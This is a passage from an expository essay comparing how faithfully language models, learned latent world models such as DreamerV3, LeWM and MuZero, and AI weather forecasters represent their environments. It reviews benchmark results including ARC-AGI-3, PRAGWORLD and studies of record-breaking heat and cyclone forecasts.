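On the 16-word grid, the four models were right about 40% of the time, both for one cell down and for two. Picking a random neighbour would be right 33% of the time for one cell down, so that result is weak evidence of a map. The result for two cells down is somewhat better evidence, because those pairs never appear next to each other in the walk. When the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, some models scored above 75%. This suggests they could often learn the rule but made little use of the grid that their activity mirrored. Lepori and colleagues call this kind of representation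 *inert*. It resembles the board in the one-layer Othello network, which a probe could read but which did not affect the network's moves.

The researchers also tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and smaller versions of both, which write out their reasoning before they answer. These models did better on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The walk contained enough information for a short program to reconstruct the grid. A 25-cell grid has 40 pairs of neighbours, so a walk of 1,500 steps passes between each pair about 37 times on average. The two Gemini models made almost no mistakes when they received the coordinates. All these models date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

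### Language models as simulators

A more direct test of a transition function is to have a language model stand in for the environment. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, gave models the history of a session and the agent's next action, and asked them to predict the environment's response. Three of the five text environments, covering household chores, simple science experiments and an adventure game, had fixed rules. The other two, an online shop and a collection of software tools, were more open-ended. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real response exactly.

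| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| Science | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| Adventure game | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| Online shop | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| Software tools | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

Scoring by exact match makes the untrained models look worse than they are, because a correct prediction in different words counts as a mistake. GPT-5's score on the science experiments rose from 13% to 49% when it was given three examples, which probably taught it more about the expected format than about science.

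Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, learned from at least 40,000 recorded sessions in each environment except the tools, for which it had 160,000 single exchanges. Engineers trained it to predict an environment's next state and then used it as a simulator, so it is a separate learned model, although the paper's title calls such systems implicit world models. Its scores are therefore better evidence of what a language model can learn than of what an ordinary chatbot already contains. Zhu similarly distinguishes between the implicit knowledge that models may pick up from general text and the improvement that comes from training on the consequences of actions.

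Li, Wang and colleagues also had agents complete whole tasks inside the Qwen simulator and then replayed their actions in the real environment. In the three environments with fixed rules, the replayed actions succeeded 91% to 96% as often as agents working directly in the real environment. In the shop, the figure was 67%, largely because the simulator had to invent search results. Supplying real search results at the start raised the figure for the GPT-4o agent from 56% to nearly 100%.

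The simulator worked well with new room layouts in the household environment. But in both the household and science environments it received a full description of the starting state, so it had less to infer, like the chess network that was given the board. The simulator was more sensitive to unfamiliar behaviour than to new layouts. When the researchers trained it only on records of GPT-4o doing science experiments, the figure for a weaker agent, GPT-4o mini, was 49%. Training it on the same amount of data from four different agents raised that figure to 81%.

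The simulator also helped the agents somewhat. In the shop, buying an item ends the session, so the agents first simulated the purchase and went ahead only if the simulator predicted success. With up to ten checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 34.9%, and GPT-5's from 51.0% to 53.3%. With up to 50 checks, GPT-5's gain shrank to half a percentage point. Li, Wang and colleagues think repeated checks push an agent into behaviour that the simulator predicts less accurately.

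### Keeping track of a conversation

*PRAGWORLD*, a benchmark that Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, tests whether language models can follow a situation described in conversation when small details change. The researchers took conversations about, for example, who left which fruit in which room, and made minimal edits such as changing "he didn't" to "he did" or "apples and oranges" to "apples or oranges". The models then answered yes-or-no questions, some of which had a different answer after the edit.

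GPT-3.5 correctly answered 71% of the questions about the original conversations and 71% of those about the edited ones, but it got both the original and all its edited versions right in only 43% of cases. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 74%, 72% and 49%. Some models gave one answer much more often than the other. The smallest Llama model was right on 96% of the questions whose answer was "no" and 11% of those whose answer was "yes", so its answers apparently did not depend on the conversation.

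These models are small or old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The scoring method is still useful, because without it, an accuracy of 71% on both versions would suggest that the edits made no difference.

### Right once and right every time

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) applied this stricter scoring to 18 recent models. Their 544 questions are easy for people and come in groups of four close variants. One question is how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a group, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

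Occasional mistakes are enough to explain a drop of this size, so the lower figure doesn't prove that these models have an incoherent picture of the world. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The five best models also got at least one answer right in four tries for every group of questions, so they had the necessary abilities but did not apply them every time.

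Two features of the exam limit what it can show about world models. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five test models had got wrong, so the failure rates are higher than they would be for ordinary easy questions. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. A model that miscounts the mugs has misread the present state, but it may still correctly predict what hot coffee does. Similarly, the taxi network had a good map but went wrong because it lost track of its position. For a user, such errors can be as bad as those caused by a faulty world model.

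Consistency is not enough either, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on graduate economics problems. Adding a red herring cut average accuracy from 55% to 44%. Yet the models' answers were about as stable over five runs, scoring 0.87 with the red herring and 0.86 without it, where 1 means the answer never changed. Someone who checked a model by asking the same question five times would have missed most of these errors. Changing the question, as Kelly and colleagues did, is more likely to expose them.

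People also make consistent mistakes. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people who got an everyday reasoning question wrong were much more likely to get it wrong again on a second attempt, and different language models tended to fail on the same questions as each other. Since people presumably have world models, a pattern of errors doesn't prove that a system has none. But soundness requires a system to apply its model correctly everywhere, and a pattern of errors does show that it doesn't.

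### Unfamiliar games and open problems

The best evidence in favour of recent models comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games without instructions. A player has to discover what each action does and what the goal is, so the test requires something close to learning a transition function from scratch. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is

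(human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human comparison player gets only 25%, which penalises blind trial and error. People with no preparation solved every game, but when the test came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%.

By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. In December, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a special setup from its developer, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). A system that only repeated patterns from its training data could hardly do this, so current models can evidently work out the rules of a small, unfamiliar world and act on them efficiently.

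Some of that ability depends on text that the model writes for itself. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% when the test discarded its reasoning after each action. It scored 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The network was the same in both cases, so its working model of the game must have been partly in its notes, which are something like the persistent, updatable record that Marcus finds missing inside language models. GPT-6 Astra could also carry notes forward. Keeping notes helps reliability if people can read them, but a mistake in them can mislead the model for the rest of the game.

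The gains may also be narrower than they appear from the scores. Anthropic built Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one puzzle with common mechanics before making a move. When another game combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The lower score comes from only one game, but we would expect this pattern if Opus 5 had partly learned what such puzzles are usually like.

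Models have also solved problems that mathematicians could not. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines. The model could not have memorised the proof, because nobody had found one before. But a mathematician needs only one correct proof, even after many failed attempts, and others can check it before anyone relies on it, whereas a model that steers a car has to be right each time.

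A model can also be good at mathematics without a complete internal representation of mathematical objects. Kvinge, Coda and colleagues found in *Probing the Limits of Mathematical World Models in LLMs* that earlier language models stored a good deal of information about numbers, such as their divisors. The representations sometimes matched a known mathematical structure, but usually only over a small range, and they were not robust.

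### Whether scale solves the problem or hides it

Larger models trained on more data have better maps of the world, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing to 100% in nine months. If this continues, the remaining failures may become too rare to matter for most purposes. But size explains only part of the improvement. Retaining one model's reasoning raised its score fivefold, and the small Qwen model predicted household events far better than much larger models that had not been trained on such events.

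Sceptics reply that higher averages make an unreliable model look reliable. Rabanser and colleagues' tests of AI agents provide some support for this. Larger models were generally more robust and better at judging their own chances of success, but often less consistent from one run to the next. Models that reason before answering were more reliable than those that don't, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

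Both sides are partly right. Larger and better-trained models do fail less often. Richens and colleagues also proved that any agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of long tasks must contain a good world model. But none of these tests shows that any current model meets the theorem's conditions.

Rarer failures are also harder to find by ordinary testing. Balogh and Jelasity's chess opponent could search for them because it had access to the rules, but for most tasks people give language models, nobody has written rules that would let a program recognise every mistake.

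## Is a separate learned model more faithful than an implicit one?

Researchers who suspect that a language model contains a world model first have to find it. Engineers can avoid that search by building the world model as a separate learned component. The computer scientist Yann LeCun made a well-known proposal of this kind in 2022. *Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence* explains that LeCun wants machines to predict the future in an abstract representation rather than pixel by pixel. A car's model could then ignore unpredictable details, such as the fluttering of leaves beside the road.

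### Encoder, latent dynamics and planner

LeCun is a co-author of a small system built on this plan, LeWM, which Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) describe in *LeWorldModel*. LeWM consists of two networks. The *encoder* turns a camera image x into a list of 192 numbers, z, called a latent state. The *predictor*, also known as the latent dynamics, takes that list and an action a, and estimates the next list:

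z = encoder(x)

ẑ′ = predictor(z, a)

A *planner* uses these networks to choose actions. It encodes the current image and an image of the goal, then tries many random sequences of actions in the predictor. It keeps the sequences that end closest to the goal, generates similar ones and repeats the process. Because prediction errors build up over time, the system carries out only the first few actions of the best plan, then takes a new image and plans again.

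Maes and colleagues train LeWM to reduce the difference between ẑ′ and the encoder's code for the next real image. They add a second training term that keeps the codes spread out. Without it, the encoder could make every prediction perfect by giving all images the same code, a failure known as collapse.

DreamerV3, a system from Google DeepMind, relies on *reconstruction* instead. Another network has to redraw the input from the latent state, so that state has to retain what was in the image. According to *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), DreamerV3 also learns to predict rewards and uses its model for practice. One network, the actor, learns which actions to choose from imagined sequences of 16 steps, while another, the critic, estimates the reward that would follow. In the real environment, the actor chooses each action without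 looking ahead. An earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), reports that performance depended mainly on reconstruction and much less on the reward and value signals.

A third system, TD-MPC2, plans as it acts and learns by predicting rewards, values and its own next latent state, without reconstructing its input.

### What makes a latent model faithful

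Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested all three systems against an exact definition. Let f(s, a) be the true next state after action a in state s, and let r(s) be the latent state that the encoder produces when the environment is in state s. The model is *faithful* if

predictor(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state and action

and if r never gives two different states the same latent state. Under the first condition, predicting an action's effect inside the model gives the same result as taking the action and encoding what happens.

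A model of the walker on five cells would be faithful if it gave each cell its own code and moved between codes as the walker moves between cells. A collapsed model with one code for all five cells would always predict the next code correctly, but it wouldn't distinguish the cells. A model with one code for the three middle cells wouldn't distinguish those cells, and it also couldn't reliably predict the next code, because a step to the right sometimes leads out of the middle and sometimes doesn't.

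Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measure the first condition with *latent rollout consistency*, or LRC. They encode the start of an episode and give the predictor the recorded actions for H steps, with no further observations. They then compare the predicted latent state ẑ with the state z that the encoder produces from the real observations:

LRC(H) = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)²

Here z̄ is the average of z over all episodes. A score of 100% means the predictions are exact, and 0% means they are no better than always guessing z̄. For the second condition, the researchers train probes to read the true positions and velocities from the latent state.

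To see what each measure can detect, they gave a planner the true simulator and added noise to its predictions. The probes still decoded the state perfectly, but LRC and reward both fell. Probes alone therefore can't detect when a model represents the current state well but predicts future states badly.

### High rewards from inaccurate predictions

The tests used three simple simulated tasks. In Pendulum and CartPole, the system has to swing a pole up and balance it. In Reacher, it has to move a two-jointed arm to a target. Each task's full state consists of three to six numbers. The researchers trained versions of each system on images and on the true state, then measured LRC on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task.

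DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards from images even though their predictions were inaccurate after only a few steps. In CartPole, the predictions of all three image-based systems drifted away from the real motion within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds of simulated time. The table gives the CartPole results after ten steps, with each velocity error as a share of the error of a probe trained on shuffled answers:

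| System | LRC, true state | LRC, images | Velocity error, true state | Velocity error, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 63.8% | 2.3% | 9.5% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 29.6% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| LeWM | 100.0% | 96.7% | 0.7% | 10.2% |

Reward was a poor guide to accuracy in both directions. A version of TD-MPC2 that received single images and the true velocities had an LRC of only 5% after 30 steps, yet it earned a reward of 865, compared with 878 for the version that received the true state. A likely reason is that TD-MPC2 gets a new observation at every step, so it never has to rely on a 30-step forecast. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also suggest that its policy and value networks may make up for errors in the predictor.

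LeWM has no such networks to rely on. Its image-based version predicted CartPole much better than the other two but scored only 151, compared with 757 for the version given the true state. Swinging the pole up takes more than 30 steps, so planning the whole movement requires predictions that stay accurate for longer than that.

The comparison is not entirely even, because half of LeWM's training data came from the same kind of random behaviour as the test, while the other two systems learned from their own attempts at the task. Some of those two systems' errors may therefore come from unfamiliar actions. That would still be a weakness in a model meant to predict the effects of different actions.

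Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that none of the systems solves its task by modelling the environment faithfully. This is slightly too strong for LeWM, since the version that received CartPole's true state solved the task and had an LRC of 99.9% after 30 steps. A separate learned model can evidently be very accurate in a simple world when the encoder doesn't have to infer the state from images.

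### Missing velocities and scrambled states

Across the three tasks, probes read positions with errors of 0–7% in most conditions, but velocities with errors of 3–22%. A single image shows where a pole is but not how fast it is moving, so the system has to infer the speed from several images. When the researchers supplied the true velocities along with the images in CartPole, TD-MPC2's ten-step LRC rose from 29.6% to 80.8% and LeWM's from 96.7% to 99.6%, but DreamerV3 did not improve.

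Images also present the state in an inconvenient form. To isolate this problem, the researchers passed the five numbers that describe CartPole through a reversible scrambling function with up to three layers. The scrambling lost no information, but LeWM solved the task only with zero or one layer. With more layers, its predictions went wrong early.

Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in *Recovered or Memorized?*, where they trained TD-MPC2 on a scrambled pendulum state. They compared it with a memoriser, which looks up the most similar recorded situation and repeats what followed. Over ten steps, TD-MPC2 clearly beat the memoriser in six of seven training setups, but over 25 steps it was no better than assuming the pendulum would stay still.

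Francisco and colleagues also nudged the latent state and compared the predicted effect with the effect of the same nudge in the true simulator. With the standard settings, the ten-step error was 1.6 times what it would have been if the model had predicted no effect. They used a linear formula to translate latent states into observations, so they may have underestimated a model that stores the motion in a more complicated form. Even so, the result suggests that following a familiar path accurately is easier than predicting the effect of a disturbance.

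### Value equivalence and MuZero

Some designers don't require their models to be faithful. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which learned these games without being given the rules. It matched AlphaZero, an earlier system that had the rules, at all three board games. For each imagined step, MuZero's model predicts only the immediate reward, the *value* (the total reward to expect from then on) and the *policy* (which actions the system is likely to choose). Its training doesn't require the latent state to match the true state or to contain enough information to redraw the board.

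The theory behind this is called *value equivalence*. In the version that Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) set out in *Proper Value Equivalence*, a model is equivalent to the environment for a set of policies if

ṽ(π, s) = v(π, s) for every policy π in the set and every state s

where ṽ is the value according to the model and v is the true value. Grimm and colleagues prove that if this holds for every policy that doesn't act at random, the best policy in the model is also the best in the environment. Many different models can meet this condition, including some that are wrong about anything that doesn't affect the reward.

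Suppose a can-collecting robot turns left and finds four cans half the time and none the other half, after which its shift ends. A model that always predicts two cans gives the left turn its correct value. But the model rules out coming back empty-handed, which happens half the time. The model could also be completely wrong about whether the robot knocks people over, as long as collisions don't change the number of cans. Value equivalence is therefore enough for maximising a given reward, but not for checking a safety specification that the reward leaves out.

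### A search that avoids the model's weak spots

MuZero doesn't fully achieve value equivalence either. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained MuZero agents on Cart Pole, the simulated moon landing Lunar Lander, and the video game Breakout. They compared the rewards the model predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards those actions earned. The predictions were very accurate over short horizons but less accurate over longer ones, even for the agent's own behaviour. They were also less accurate for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training gave very inaccurate evaluations of the better policies the same agents learned later, so planning with an early model would probably not have found those policies.

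These errors do less damage than one might expect because of the way MuZero searches. It imagines many possible futures and, at each point, explores the action a with the highest score:

Q(a) + c · π(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the action's estimated value so far, π(a) is the probability that the policy network gives it, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total for all actions, and c is a weight that changes very slowly. If the search has tried two actions equally often, one with a policy probability of 1% gets a ninetieth of the bonus of one with 90%. The search therefore mostly tries actions that the agent usually takes, which are the ones the model predicts best.

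He and colleagues removed this guidance by giving every action the same probability. Planning with the learned model then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some extent, but much less well than planning with the true simulator. The test was harder than MuZero's normal task, because the researchers also replaced the value network with long random sequences of imagined actions. In Lunar Lander, these sequences could extend the search to 128 steps, though training had used only ten. Even so, the results show that the model could not support an unguided search for better strategies.

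The evidence from board games is more favourable. In Go, MuZero played as well as a system with a perfect model even when it searched for 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. In Atari video games, longer searches helped only slightly. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues added a network that turns MuZero's latent states back into pictures. In Go and Gomoku, the pictures matched the real game well even after long imagined sequences, though some stones became blurred. In three Atari games, the pictures were reliable for about five steps, the length used in training. Guei and colleagues found that planning could compensate for many of the errors, but very large searches made MuZero play worse.

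### Training a new player inside the model

A good agent can thus conceal a poor model by staying where the model is accurate. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, tested this by taking the agent away. They trained five systems to play Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth and the first side to reach 21 points wins. They then froze each world model and trained a new policy entirely inside it. Finally, they had the new policy play the real game, with these average results:

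| System | Original agent | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

The score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, so −21 is the worst possible result. Each row comes from a single training run, but the pattern was similar across a set of 26 Atari games. For each of the four systems tested, new policies did worse than the original agents in at least 22 games.

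When Lu and colleagues let an outside player control the frozen models, balls disappeared, reversed direction for no reason or bounced incorrectly off paddles. The same models produced consistent pictures when the original agents were in control. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model may only need to generate useful practice close to the agent's current behaviour, because new experience keeps correcting the model during training. Tests on models frozen earlier in training supported this explanation for DreamerV3 and DIAMOND, but not for Simulus.

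Probes make such models look more accurate. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) examined DIAMOND, which generates each new image by gradually removing noise, and IRIS, which converts images into symbols and predicts the next ones with a transformer. In Pong, linear probes read the ball's position with an R² of 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND. In Breakout, they read the ball's horizontal position fairly well (0.85 and 0.81) but its height only weakly (0.58 and 0.57). The part of IRIS that encodes single images already accounted for nearly all of the horizontal reading, so this result is mostly evidence of good perception.

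Zhang also shifted IRIS's internal activity in Breakout along the directions the probes had found. Larger shifts changed the model's predictions more, with a correlation of about 0.97, so activity along these directions affects the predictions. But a large enough shift in almost any direction might also change them. The edits to OthelloGPT were a stricter test, because researchers checked whether the new predictions were correct for the edited board.

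These results are compatible with the failures in Pong, because the probes found a good map on Andreas's scale, but training a new policy inside the model requires a reliable orrery.

### What a separate place makes possible

None of these studies compared a separate learned model with an implicit one trained on the same task, so they don't show that either kind is generally more faithful. The agent that learned Sokoban without an explicit model still learned part of a transition function. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 have a component designed to learn one, but what it learned was inaccurate, so including such a component doesn't guarantee accurate predictions.

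A separate model makes errors much easier to find, as Lu and colleagues showed by running such models without their agents. Maes and colleagues made objects in LeWM's environments suddenly jump to random places, then compared the model's predictions with what happened. The gap between prediction and observation rose sharply in all three environments tested, while a sudden change of colour had a weaker effect. A warning based on this gap would come only after the prediction had failed.

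Engineers can also replace a faulty model and measure the improvement. Lu and colleagues suspected that training put too little weight on the ball in Pong, which covers so few pixels that drawing it wrongly barely increases the training loss. They retrained the models with an extra penalty for errors around the ball. New policies trained inside four of the five models then scored about 6 to 12 points higher, though they all still lost on average. The fifth model, STORM, did not improve, because its main fault was responding poorly to actions.

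This repair depended on people knowing that the ball mattered, just as the CartPole improvement depended on people knowing that velocities were missing. Engineers may lack that knowledge in a less familiar environment. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) warns that latent models can fit too closely to the tasks and robot bodies in their training data, so a model that passes its tests on one robot needs testing again on a different one.

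## Weather forecasting: learned and physical models side by side

Weather centres now run physical and learned models of the same atmosphere every day, and they can check both sets of forecasts against the actual weather within a week or two. This makes weather the best direct comparison of the two kinds of model. The atmosphere is also far more complicated than Pong or a balancing pole, and people use the forecasts to decide whether to evacuate.

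### Two models of one atmosphere

A physical weather model is an explicitly designed model that divides the atmosphere into cells and uses the equations of fluid motion and heat to calculate how the wind, temperature, pressure and moisture in each cell will change. The usual benchmark is HRES, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Its cells are about 9 km across and form 137 layers (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*). Many clouds and gusts are smaller than a cell, so scientists write formulas that approximate their combined effects. A forecast takes hours on a supercomputer.

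A learned weather model is a neural network that takes the state of the whole atmosphere and predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later. It repeats this step, using each output as the next input, to forecast up to two weeks ahead. Like the model inside DreamerV3, it is a separate learned model. Each forecast takes only minutes.

The learned models depend on the physical ones. Most train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by fitting an earlier version of its physical model to historical observations. They also usually start each forecast from ECMWF's *analysis*, an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere that combines new observations with a physical model. The comparison therefore tests only how well each kind of model predicts later weather from an estimate of the present.

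### Record heat, cold and wind

Learned models generally have better average scores than physical models. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, asked whether this also holds for weather more extreme than the training data for the same place. For every grid cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They then collected every case in 2020 that broke one of these records: 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. There were far fewer separate events, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

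The study compared HRES with three learned models: GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and FuXi from a team in Shanghai. Over the whole year, all three had smaller errors than HRES for wind at nearly every lead time (the time between a forecast and the weather it describes), and GraphCast and FuXi had smaller errors for temperature at most lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate than all three at almost every lead time. The results for 2018 were similar.

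The learned models also forecast temperatures that were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold ones. The error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as if the forecasts for each place had a soft cap. HRES showed much less of this bias. Erich Fischer, one of the researchers, called the result a "warning shot" against replacing physical models too quickly (Tandon 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*).

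### Storms removed from the training data

A record for one place may be ordinary somewhere else, so this test doesn't show what happens when the training data contains nothing comparable. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested that case in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, using an early learned model called FourCastNet. Tropical cyclones are stronger when the air pressure at their centre is lower, so the researchers removed every training sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. This left storms of roughly Categories 1 and 2 but none of Categories 3 to 5. They trained five networks on this data, five on the full data and five on data with a random quarter of the samples missing. They then tested the networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

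The networks trained on the full data or a random subset of it predicted the storms' strengthening fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated it. Those trained without strong storms predicted pressures barely below 980 hPa, while a Category 5 storm in ERA5 is below about 970. If a storm was already stronger than anything in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. They forecast Hurricane Lee, a Category 5 storm in 2023, as a moderate Category 3. All the networks were about equally accurate on ordinary global weather, so the problem didn't show up in the usual scores.

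The researchers also removed strong storms from only one ocean, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These networks did much better on Category 5 storms in that ocean, evidently because they had learned from strong storms in the other. Strong storms outside the tropics can have equally low pressure, but they had been in the training data throughout and hadn't helped, probably because a different physical mechanism drives them.

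Learning from other regions may also explain how some learned models forecast extreme rain near Dubai. In April 2024, the area received 60 mm in 12 hours, when the most in the models' training data for that area was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's own learned model, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. FuXi got the timing right but forecast less than 33 mm. Similar storms with as much rain or more had occurred elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, and the researchers think the models drew on those, which they call *translocation*. They found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai. Retraining GraphCast without the other storms would have been a better test, but it was too expensive. ECMWF's physical model also forecast the rain quite accurately.

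### Forecasts that aim at an average

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue that the comparison with HRES was unfair. A network trained to minimise squared error does best by forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record for a town is 40°C, and tomorrow there is a 30% chance of 42°C and a 70% chance of 37°C. The best forecast by squared error is 38.5°C, which is below the record, however well the network has learned the odds. HRES is a single run of a physical model, so it forecasts one possible outcome, which might be 42°C or 37°C.

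This accounts well for learned models that forecast too few records. It fits less well with another finding by Zhang and colleagues, that HRES's advantage was largest at short lead times, when there is usually the least uncertainty to average over. Wessel and colleagues themselves attribute only some of the reported weakness to the choice of comparison.

Their alternative is to compare *ensembles*, sets of forecasts that differ slightly from one another. If 15 of an ensemble's 50 forecasts exceed the record, the forecast chance of breaking it is 30%. Wessel and colleagues compared ECMWF's physical ensemble with two learned ones from Google DeepMind, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, on forecasts of heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. They also tested a statistically corrected version of the physical ensemble. The correction uses forecasts from 2018 and 2019 to estimate how far off the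 ensemble tends to be in each place, then shifts the new forecasts and adjusts their spread.

The table shows how often a record exceeded every member of an ensemble, so that the forecast missed it completely. It also shows how many records occurred for every 100 that the forecast probabilities implied, and the improvement in the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 for none). The last two columns are for forecasts three days ahead.

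| Ensemble | Records above every member | Records per 100 forecast | Brier score, gain over physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 39–45% | 148 | – |
| Physical, corrected | 9–16% | 72 | 14% |
| GenCast | 11–21% | about 95 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 97 | 24% |

The correction adds no physics, yet it removed most of the complete misses. This suggests that the physical ensemble missed those records largely because its forecasts were locally biased and too similar to one another. But the corrected ensemble forecast more records than occurred, so the learned ensembles still gave better probabilities.

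Forecast scores also depend on which dataset is used to represent the actual weather. For 2022, ECMWF's analysis contains 795,818 heat records and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. Wessel and colleagues used the analysis for their main results. When they used ERA5 instead, the learned ensembles lost much of their advantage, and at some lead times the physical ensemble had the better Brier score for records.

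The learned ensembles also did better when checked against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations, a more independent test, but their lead was smaller. WeatherNext 2's advantage for records three days ahead was 10% instead of 24%. Half of the station records lay above every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the uncorrected physical ensemble. Some of these misses are unavoidable because a station measures one spot, while a forecast covers a whole grid cell. Still, people preparing for a local record can't assume that either kind of ensemble will include it.

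These results are compatible with FourCastNet's failure on strong storms. The temperatures that broke London's local record in July 2022 are common in hotter places, so a network could forecast them by translocation, which means applying what it learned from those places to London.

### Misses and false alarms

Zhang has since worked with other researchers to find out why studies of extremes disagree. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared HRES with three learned models on records in 2022, each giving single forecasts from one to ten days ahead. From the rates they report, we can work out what happened for every 100 heat records:

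| Model | Records forecast | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES caught the most records but also gave by far the most false alarms. When researchers score only the cases in which a record occurred, false alarms don't count and HRES generally comes first. On another measure, which penalises false alarms about three times as heavily as misses, HRES did considerably worse than all the learned models at longer lead times. In the original study, Zhang and colleagues had tried to account for false alarms by also scoring cases in which the forecast exceeded the record, and HRES still did better. That check includes false alarms but leaves out the records that a model missed.

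Which model is better depends partly on how people will use the forecast. HRES caught about 26 more records than Aurora but raised 88 more false alarms. It is therefore the better choice if missing a record does at least 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm, which could easily be true of a deadly heatwave. But a city using Aurora could also catch more records, with more false alarms, by issuing a warning whenever the forecast came within, say, a degree of the record.

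That kind of adjustment works only if the forecasts contain the necessary information. Biegert and colleagues found that HRES and the learned models had roughly equal information about record-breaking weather, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind. Their earlier study used past outcomes to convert each single forecast into a set of probabilities, and found that GraphCast and FuXi were then more informative than HRES about most extremes. The learned models' forecasts may be too mild, but users can correct much of that if they have data on how earlier forecasts turned out.

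### Hurricanes

Tropical cyclones are a harder test than heat because their strongest winds cover a much smaller area than most of the surrounding weather pattern. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested learned ensembles on 178 cyclones. FGN, the network behind WeatherNext 2, forecast storm positions better than the physical ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare. But FGN and GenCast both forecast peak winds that were too weak, while the physical ensemble's were closer to ECMWF's analysis. ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds, and the learned models' winds remained close to ERA5's even after further training on ECMWF's analysis.

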